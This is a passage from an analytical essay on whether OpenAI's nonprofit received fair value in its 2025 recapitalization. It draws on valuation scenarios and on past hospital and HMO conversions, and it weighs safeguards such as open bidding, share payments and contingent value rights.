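Mowshowitz makes the harshest accusation in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He estimates that the charity lost more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for over $500 billion. He thinks most of the profit OpenAI might earn lay above the caps on investors' returns and so belonged to the charity.

A loss of $250 billion would mean that the old claim was worth at least $380 billion, about three quarters of the company at its October 2025 valuation. The claim could have been worth nearly that much even with no chance of transformative AI. Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps came to about $272 billion. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, an average of $500 billion. Half the time, the old claim would pay the $728 billion above the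 caps, so it would be worth $364 billion, which is $234 billion more than the shares.

The $500 billion loss is harder to defend. The charity's old claim would have to have been worth at least $630 billion, more than the entire company was worth at the price buyers were paying in October 2025. Someone who thinks the market badly underestimates transformative AI could believe that. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, says only that the public gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

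Defenders of the exchange can point out that the charity reportedly held only about 2 percent of the old company, plus a distant claim on profits above the caps. At a $500 billion valuation, 2 percent is worth $10 billion, so the charity appears to have multiplied its wealth by 13.

The 2 percent figure comes from 2023 press reports and probably refers to a capped stake that the charity received in 2019. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says that the charity got this stake in exchange for assets it moved into the new partnership, and that an independent valuation supported the terms. Besides this stake, the charity held a right to profits above the caps. Comparing 2 percent with 26 percent therefore implicitly values that right, the most disputed of the charity's claims, at zero.

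The argument that any payout was far off is stronger. OpenAI had told investors that it could reinvest all its cash and might never make a profit. At a 15 percent discount rate, $1 trillion received in 20 years is worth $61 billion today. Taylor said the recapitalization gave the charity a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The Foundation's giving has started slowly, however. According to Slashdot, it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, although it owned its new shares for only the last two months of that year.

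Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, proposed a way to avoid pricing the old right directly. The consumer advocacy group suggested starting with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation and subtracting what the company would have been worth if the caps had stayed. It thought the charity should receive at least this difference, which it suspected was more than $100 billion.

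This test is appealing because removing a cap doesn't create profit by itself. If investors will pay more for the same holding once the cap is gone, they are partly paying for money that would otherwise have gone to the charity. But a simpler structure may attract new investment that makes the company more valuable, and the charity has a weaker claim to all of that gain. The test could also set the minimum too low. Investors who ignored transformative AI would pay little to remove a cap they never expected to reach, even if the charity was giving up something very valuable.

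Public Citizen also wanted the payment to go to independent charities. This wouldn't have changed the value of the old right, but the recipients would have had no ties to OpenAI and a strong reason to bargain for a higher price.

OpenAI rejected the EyesOnOpenAI petition's demand for a valuation. Its lawyers argued in a letter that the petitioners wanted the assets valued as if control were changing hands, when the charity was going to keep control. They also dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion bid as a sham. These are reasonable objections to paying the charity a full control premium, but its financial claims still need to be valued. In the same letter, the lawyers also wrote that the charity would exchange its economic interests for shares, and both the interests and the shares need a price whether or not control changes.

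### Did OpenAI have to remove the caps?

The best argument for the recapitalization is that the old right would have been worth much less without it. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change. Without the change, investors could have reclaimed $6.6 billion and withheld up to $20 billion more. OpenAI also pointed to its rivals' budgets. Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion.

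The charity had to choose between shares in a well-funded company and a right to the profits of a poorly funded one. If the example lab has a 2 percent chance of the $30 trillion outcome and caps of $5 trillion, the old right is worth $500 billion and the shares are worth $281 billion, so the exchange looks bad. But if keeping the caps would have left the lab short of money and cut that chance to 1 percent, the old right would have been worth only $250 billion, and the charity would have been better off taking the shares. The two options are worth the same if keeping the caps would have cut the chance to about 1.1 percent.

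Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on money it had already received. He also doubts that existing investors would have asked for refunds. Those who invested at a $157 billion valuation could have reclaimed their money with 9 percent interest, but the company's valuation had since reached $500 billion. Ignoring dilution, it would have had to fall by more than 60 percent before a refund after two years was worth more than the investment. Such a large fall wasn't impossible, because the $500 billion price already assumed a restructuring.

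OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which suggests that investors liked the new structure. But we don't know how much they would have invested if OpenAI had removed the caps only for new investors. Microsoft and other earlier investors may have had enough bargaining power to insist on better terms. If so, the exchange may have been the best the charity could get, but the board should be able to show what it received for each concession. Based on the public record, OpenAI's argument justifies uncapped shares for new investors better than it justifies removing the caps on earlier investors' shares.

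### Which beliefs would make the exchange fair?

Not For Private Gain declined to give a simple verdict on the final terms. Its statement, which Whitmer co-signed, calls them a substantial improvement on the first plan, mainly because of the safety and control provisions. The group would be pleased if the charity's new shares and warrant matched the expected value of its old claims under the projections that OpenAI showed investors. It thinks this is unlikely and would regard a shortfall as a loss for the public.

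Its standard is sensible, but the projections may be the wrong ones. Companies usually show investors a single forecast of ordinary success. If OpenAI's forecast put the company's eventual value at $2 trillion and the caps totaled $5 trillion, the old right would appear worthless, and even a small shareholding would look generous. A fair test needs a range of outcomes with probabilities, including some that a company would leave out of a presentation to investors.

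The October 2025 valuation doesn't settle the matter either, because companies with very different prospects can have the same valuation. A company is worth $500 billion if it has an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, but also if it has a 20 percent chance of being worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent chance of being worth $30 trillion, and is otherwise worth nothing. With caps of $5 trillion, the charity gains about $120 billion from the exchange in the first case, after giving up its 2 percent stake. In the second, it loses about $125 billion before counting the warrant.

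A large enough warrant could make up for such a loss. The next table uses the example lab again, without the 2 percent stake. It shows how much of the company the warrant would have to add to the Foundation's 26 percent in the $30 trillion outcome for the exchange to be even.

| Total of the caps | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.27 trillion | no warrant is large enough | no warrant is large enough | no warrant is large enough |
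| $0.74 trillion | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| $5 trillion | none needed | 37% | 50% |
| $10 trillion | none needed | 20% | 33% |
| $20 trillion | none needed | none needed | none needed |

The exchange looks fair to someone who thinks the caps reached several trillion dollars and the top outcome was very unlikely. It was also fair if the caps were so high that the charity would rarely have collected anything. If Levine's estimate was right, the charity got a bad deal even without transformative AI, unless keeping the caps would have badly damaged the company.

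Levine's figure was probably too low by 2025. If it left out the two funding rounds before the recapitalization, and those investors had caps of ten times their money, the total would have been about $738 billion. The caps may also have grown by 20 percent a year, as press reports said they would. After ten years of such growth, that total would have a present value of about $1.1 trillion at a 15 percent discount rate. The old right would then be worth more than the shares, excluding the warrant, only if p was above about 0.6 percent.

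The Foundation's tax filing lists $26.8 billion of rights to shares. If those rights are the warrant, and that value is right, the warrant covers about an eighth of the $219 billion shortfall when the caps are $5 trillion and p is 2 percent. But the figure is also consistent with a larger warrant and a lower p.

The most important missing facts are the caps' total and the order of payment, because they determine whether the charity needed transformative AI to collect anything. OpenAI could publish both without revealing much about its present finances, since the caps no longer apply. The public would also need to know the warrant's share count and exercise price. The public part of OpenAI's listing document will probably have to describe the warrant, because buyers will want to know how much it could dilute their stakes.

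Two other disclosures would help outsiders judge the valuers' work. One is the scenarios that Moelis and the board's advisers used, with their probabilities. If OpenAI didn't pass its caps in any of those scenarios, the choice of scenarios set the old right's value at zero. The other is a breakdown of the $41.55 billion accounting loss for 2025, which Quartz (2026) ties to the restructuring. The breakdown could indicate how much some investors gained that year, although part of any gain would reflect the company's growth.

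### Could the terms still change?

In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk asked the court to unwind the recapitalization, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. David Schizer, an expert witness questioned by Musk's lawyer, testified that the charity had given up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 recapitalization. He thought it hadn't adequately evaluated what it was giving up, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer was criticizing the board's process, and a careless process can still produce a fair price. The court never ruled on his criticism because it dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late.

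California remains the most likely source of a new challenge. Aguilar and Bracy say the attorney general's office, responding to a records request, confirmed that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They don't report its scope, so it's unclear whether it covers the price. Attorney General Bonta has since sued the Foundation and the company over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, neither of which would require a court to value the old right.

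Other officials are looking at conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* says that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing. Evidence that a conflicted director shaped the exchange would strengthen a challenge to its terms, but these inquiries don't value what the charity gave up or received.

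EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses its governance risks. Aguilar and Bracy warn that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares. Raising the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to 36 percent would require OpenAI to issue new shares equal to about 16 percent of existing shares. At the $852 billion valuation, this would move $85 billion to the Foundation and shrink every other holder's share of the company by about 14 percent. Before a listing, investors and employees who gained from the removal of the caps would bear most of that cost. After a listing, public investors who had paid full price for their shares would bear some of it.

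## Have public claims been undervalued before, and which safeguards helped?

Since the 1980s, hundreds of US hospitals and health insurers have converted from charities to for-profit companies, and each time someone had to decide what the new owners owed the public. The usual rule, which also bound OpenAI's charity, was that the business could change owners as long as its value stayed in charity. Most buyers therefore paid a foundation, which spent the money on health or other local causes. Enough time has passed to check some of the prices they paid.

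### Four health plans that soared

The most extreme prices were for HMOs, insurers that provide care through a fixed network of doctors for a set fee. *Is the Selling Price Too Low?* (1998), a guide by the advocacy groups Consumers Union and Community Catalyst, lists four HMOs that converted in the mid-1980s.

| HMO | Paid to charity | Value soon afterward | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PacifiCare | $360,000 (1984) | $45.3 million (1985) | 126-fold |
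| Inland Health Care | $663,000 (1985) | $37.5 million (1986) | 57-fold |
| Foundation Health | $78 million (1984) | $302.5 million (1985) | 3.9-fold |
| Family Health Plan | $38.5 million (1984) | $135.6 million (1986) | 3.5-fold |

By 1994, PacifiCare was worth $2.2 billion, about 6,000 times what charity had received. This is weak evidence about the 1984 price, because ten years of growth and new investment could explain much of the rise. The company's 1985 value is better evidence, although it may include new investment too. Even if investors had put in $40 million by then, the rest of its value would have been 15 times the payment to charity.

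The list contains only companies that did well. Suppose 50 charities each sell an HMO for $4 million, and a year later one HMO is worth $200 million and the other 49 have failed. Together, the buyers paid $200 million for HMOs that are now worth $200 million. But people would remember only the successful HMO, and its charity would seem to have received 2 percent of what it was worth.

Luck of this kind could explain the last two rows of the table. If buyers wanted a return of 15 percent a year, a fairly priced company had at most a 30 percent chance of rising as much as Foundation Health did. The limit is about 2 percent for a rise like Inland's and about 1 in 110 for one like PacifiCare's. Unless someone picked these cases from well over a hundred conversions, at least one of the charities probably sold far too cheaply.

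### Who got the money

Later conversions attracted more scrutiny. In 1991 another California HMO, Health Net, proposed to convert and valued itself at $108 million, or about $129 for each of its 840,000 members. Consumers Union argued that this was far too low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net’s Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Health Net's managers stood to earn millions from the conversion, so they had a reason to prefer a low figure.

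The outcome could also depend more on state politics than on any valuation. When Blue Cross of California became a company, two new foundations received $3.3 billion, which The American Prospect credits to years of pressure from consumer groups and regulators. A 1995 Georgia law let the state's Blue Cross plan convert without using its assets for the public's benefit, and policyholders received the shares. Consumer Reports (2013) recounts that several nonprofit groups sued.

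New York State took the proceeds from the conversion of Empire Blue Cross. *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how the state used them to subsidize health care institutions and repay political obligations. So even when a charity is sold for its full value, the money may not reach the people the charity was meant to serve.

### Did hospital buyers underpay?

Hospitals provide better statistical evidence because so many were sold. Health Progress reports that about 34 nonprofit hospitals converted in 1994 and 59 in 1995, up from an average of nine a year in the previous decade. National chains were competing to buy them, and bidders could estimate a hospital's value fairly well from its recent earnings.

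Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, studied 135 hospital sales between 1990 and 2000. For-profit buyers paid about $1.27 for each dollar of a for-profit hospital's assets but only 80 cents for each dollar of a nonprofit's. (The paper's text gives 58 cents, but its averages show that nonprofit buyers paid that amount.) After Gertler and Kuan adjusted for differences in earnings, the gap shrank to about 8 percent and was not statistically significant. They concluded that nonprofits did not sell too cheaply to for-profit buyers.

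However, the data can't rule out a fairly serious loss, because the margin of error runs from a discount of a third to a premium of more than a quarter. For-profit buyers in the sample paid an average of $61 million for a nonprofit hospital. If that was a third below the average hospital's value, the public lost an average of about $30 million per sale.

Gertler and Kuan also argued that the market was competitive, partly because prices rose in proportion to hospitals' assets, but this would have happened even if every nonprofit had sold for 30 percent too little. It also doesn't prove much that nonprofits sold for the same multiple of earnings as for-profit hospitals. Bidders should have paid extra for a nonprofit if a new owner could raise its earnings. The lack of a premium could mean that nonprofits had little room to improve, as Gertler and Kuan thought, or that buyers kept the gains.

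In *Hospital Conversions* (2000), Sloan, Taylor and Conover tested prices more directly. They studied ten deals in North and South Carolina, forecast each hospital's cash flows, and calculated the buyer's yearly return. If that return was above the buyer's cost of capital (the return its investors and lenders required), the price was too low.

Five of the seven for-profit buyers earned less than their cost of capital. The other two each earned 9.4 percent, above their costs of capital of 6.3 and 7.7 percent. So most communities that sold to for-profit buyers seem to have received more than a fair price.

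The numbers are rough, because eight of the ten deals were too recent to have results, and the forecasts relied on experience in Tennessee. One forecast gave the buyer of Hilton Head Hospital a return of −1.8 percent. The buyer, a hospital chain, probably expected more, and may have been counting on a planned retirement community for 40,000 people, which the forecast left out. For another hospital, Mary Black, cutting costs by 20 percent would have raised the buyer's return from about −0.5 percent to 6.2 percent, almost exactly its cost of capital.

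The General Accounting Office, a research agency of Congress, analyzed 14 conversions, and Sloan and colleagues also cite this analysis as evidence that most buyers overpaid. But the agency's report, *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), states that it did not determine whether the hospitals sold at fair market value.

On this evidence, for-profit chains did not systematically take advantage of nonprofit hospitals, though some individual prices may have been too low. The HMOs are a closer match for a frontier lab because they were growing quickly and most of their value lay in future earnings. A multiple of last year's earnings is not much help in valuing such a firm.

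### Friendly buyers and missing services

The largest discounts went to buyers the sellers trusted. Gertler and Kuan found that nonprofit hospitals sold to nonprofit buyers for 43 percent less than for-profit hospitals with similar earnings would have. Religious sellers gave the discount to other religious nonprofits but apparently not to secular ones, although the groups were small. This suggests sellers accepted less from buyers who shared their mission. For example, Venice Hospital in Florida rejected a for-profit chain in favor of a nonprofit system whose culture and charitable mission its board liked.

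A shared mission can also make a seller careless. In the Carolina study, Wake County transferred about $400 million of hospital assets to a new nonprofit. In exchange, the nonprofit guaranteed $159 million of county debt and promised to treat poor patients without the county's usual subsidy. Sloan and colleagues estimated the nonprofit's return at 253 percent a year. OpenAI's charity was also dealing with an organization it trusted, since most of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board.

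Even a fair price may leave out something the public loses. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, studied 5,064 US hospitals, of which 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. Many converted because they were already in financial trouble, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so the researchers used changes in state laws that made conversion easier or harder.

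They found that hospitals that converted spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then had more emergency visits. Sloan and colleagues had found no systematic cut in services, but their study was much smaller. A payment to a foundation could cover the loss of these services only if someone had counted that loss in the price.

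### Safeguards that depend on an estimate

By August 1997, 24 states had passed laws on conversions. California's law, in effect from that January, required a public meeting, a study of the effects on local health care, and either an expert valuation or a bidding process (Consumer Reports, *White Knights*, 2013). States are still adding rules. In 2023, Minnesota's legislature ordered a study of conversions by nonprofit HMOs, and it has since closed many of the gaps the study found, according to the Minnesota Department of Health.

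One safeguard is an independent adviser, who has less reason to approve a low price if their fee doesn't depend on the deal closing. Georgia goes further and requires both the seller and the attorney general to hire an expert, according to PYA's *Navigating Nonprofit Consolidations* (2018). But the evidence that fees matter is weak, since Calomiris and Hitscherich found that fees contingent on closing made little difference to prices in ordinary takeovers.

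A flat fee also doesn't stop an adviser from hoping for later work from the buyer. All three chains in GAO's study had hired some of the hospitals' consultants for other business. One chain, Quorum, hired a hospital's own valuation firm to do accounting work on that hospital after the deal closed.

Independent advisers can also make the same mistake. GAO found that bankers commonly valued a nonprofit hospital at six times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Consumers Union and Community Catalyst reported that the stock market valued hospital chains at eight to ten times theirs. Part of that gap is reasonable, because a single hospital is riskier than a chain, but a second adviser who also multiplies by six won't reveal whether the rest is. Similarly, if two advisers both leave transformative AI out of their forecasts for a lab, their agreement doesn't show that their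 valuation is fair.

Publishing a valuation lets critics challenge its assumptions before the deal closes. Consumers Union could challenge Health Net's $108 million valuation because the plan was on file with a state agency. In most of the conversions GAO reviewed, neither side would hand over a full contract or the documents behind the valuation, even to investigators working for Congress.

Publishing the valuation too early can hurt the seller, though. A bidder who learns that a hospital's adviser would accept $50 million has little reason to offer $70 million. A charity can avoid this by publishing it after the final bids but before regulators approve the sale.

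For a frontier lab, the valuer's assumptions would be more useful than the final number. If a valuer publishes the total of the caps, the payoff in each scenario and the probabilities, a reader who disagrees about the probability of the top outcome can substitute another number and recalculate. Publication can help even if nobody trusts the valuer's estimate of that probability. The advisers who reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization for the attorneys general have published no such information.

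People with nothing to gain from the deal, rather than directors who will own shares in the new company, should approve what it pays the old charity. In all three joint ventures that GAO studied, some people sat on both the nonprofit and the for-profit board, which GAO warned created a potential conflict of interest.

Wake County's terms suggest that independence alone isn't enough. Its officials were trying to protect care for the poor and save taxpayers money, but still gave up an extremely profitable business. Independent directors may also know less about finance than the buyer does. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found in *Control Without Ownership* that directors of nonprofit hospitals have less financial experience than those of for-profit ones.

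An attorney general can add a second layer of approval. Consumer Reports' *A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* (2020) would require the attorney general's approval for any conversion involving assets of $5 million or more. Herpfer and colleagues found that hospitals in states with higher legal hurdles were substantially less likely to convert. Such hurdles could protect the public from bad deals but could also block good ones. Six of the ten Carolina hospitals seem to have been at risk of closing before their deals.

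A regulator can spot a conflict of interest or a missing document without knowing what a business is worth. But to decide whether the price is too low, it has to estimate the business's value, and for a lab that estimate depends on p, which is disputed.

### Safeguards that can work without one

**Open bidding** among several serious bidders means the seller doesn't need to know the right price. Gertler and Kuan cite a nonprofit whose sale price rose 15-fold after public scrutiny led to a bidding war. In the Carolina study, at least seven companies competed for Cherokee Memorial Hospital in South Carolina, and the winner earned less than its cost of capital. Only eight of the 14 hospitals in GAO's study received more than one bid, and six accepted the highest.

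Few buyers could afford a frontier lab, and a charity may have good reasons to refuse the richest ones. But the charity could sell a small part of its claim to find out what the rest is worth. If OpenAI's charity had auctioned 1 percent of its old right to profits above the caps, a winning bid of $3 billion would have implied a value of about $300 billion for the whole right. The board could have compared that with the market price of the shares it was offered.

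This test would have been far from perfect. The most optimistic bidders would have set the price, so it might have overstated the value of the whole right. But bidders would also have wanted a discount because OpenAI decided when to distribute profits. Still, the price would have been evidence from people with money at stake, which no published valuation of the old right provides.

Consumers Union and Community Catalyst recommended that buyers pay partly in cash and partly in shares of the new company. A low valuation then harms the charity less, because it reduces the cash but not the charity's percentage of the company. If PacifiCare's charity had taken half of its $360,000 in shares at the same valuation, it would have owned half the company. A year later, that half would have been worth about $22.6 million, assuming no new investors.

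Shares can also fall, and a list of companies that soared leaves out charities that held shares in less successful ones. The example lab from the earlier sections has a 50% chance of ending up worthless, so a charity paid only in its shares would have the same chance of getting nothing unless it sold some early.

One of the Carolina foundations took a 20 percent stake in its old hospital and later sold that stake to the chain that had bought the rest, because its directors thought the foundation could earn more elsewhere. Selling early reduces the risk, but a stake in a single private hospital has few possible buyers, so the foundation may have had little bargaining power on price.

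Shares protect a charity best when they are the same kind of claim that it gave up. The OpenAI Foundation received ordinary shares in exchange for a right that paid only above the caps. Its 26 percent stake protected it if OpenAI's overall valuation was too low, but not if the negotiators were wrong about p.

A partial exchange would have limited that risk. If the caps are $5 trillion and p is 2 percent, the charity loses $219 billion by exchanging its whole right for 26 percent of the example lab, but $66 billion by exchanging 30 percent of the right for 7.8 percent of the shares. If p is 0.5 percent, it gains $43 billion from the full exchange and $13 billion from the partial one. Investors might have refused a partial exchange, since they wanted the caps removed completely.

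A buyer can promise a top-up payment if the business soon turns out to be worth more. A clause giving PacifiCare's charity half of any increase in value over the next two years would have brought the charity about $22 million. The contract would have to subtract new investment from the increase, and the buyer would probably offer less at the start. A two-year clause does little for a lab whose most valuable outcome may be 15 years away, and it gives the buyer a reason to delay good news until the clause expires.

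A right to buy the business back offers similar protection. When a South Carolina county sold Piedmont Memorial Hospital in 1981, it kept options to buy the hospital back in 1988 and 1995. Sloan and colleagues call this arrangement highly favorable to the seller, but the buyer earned more than its cost of capital. Such arrangements had become uncommon by the time of their study.

### Contingent value rights

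A contingent value right is a security that pays if a company reaches a stated milestone. It can let a buyer and seller make a deal without agreeing on the odds. Suppose a charity wants to sell its 10 percent stake in the example lab. The charity thinks p, the chance of the $30 trillion outcome, is 2 percent, so it values the stake at $108 billion. The buyer thinks p is 0.5 percent and values the stake at $64.5 billion, so no cash price will satisfy both.

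Now suppose the buyer offers $50 billion in cash plus $2.9 trillion if the lab reaches its top outcome. In billions of dollars:

value of the offer = 50 + 2,900p = value of the stake

The charity values the offer at $108 billion and the buyer puts its cost at $64.5 billion, so each thinks the price is exactly fair. They would also agree if p were 5 percent or zero. The charity gets $50 billion that it can spend now, and neither side has to persuade the other about transformative AI, though they still have to agree that the lab has an even chance of failing.

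The contingent payment has to be very large for this to work. If it were only $1 trillion, the charity would want at least $88 billion in cash and the buyer would pay at most $59.5 billion. A small contingent right may make a deal's terms look balanced without resolving most of the disagreement. The buyer must also be able to pay $2.9 trillion, so the right would probably have to be a claim on the lab's own shares.

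The wording of a milestone matters as much as the amount it pays. In 2019 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought its rival Celgene partly with rights that would pay $9 each if US regulators approved all three of a set of drugs by set dates. One approval came about five weeks late, so the rights paid nothing.

A deadline can also reward speed over caution. Suppose the example lab would reach its top outcome in year 14, but a two-year pause for safety work would delay that to year 16. If p is 2 percent, the charity's right to $2.9 trillion is worth $58 billion. Without a deadline, the pause would cost the charity about $14 billion at a 15 percent discount rate. If the right expired after 15 years, the charity would lose all $58 billion. A charity that also controlled the lab's safety decisions would then lose about four times as much money by agreeing to the pause. The OpenAI Foundation's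 warrant raises the same concern because it has a share-price test after 15 years.

If a safety committee orders a pause, the contract could extend the charity's right by the length of the pause. Investors might worry that the charity would order a pause just to keep its right from expiring, so someone without a financial interest should confirm the reason. Payments that rise gradually with the company's success would also help, because the charity would then lose only a little if the company narrowly missed a target.
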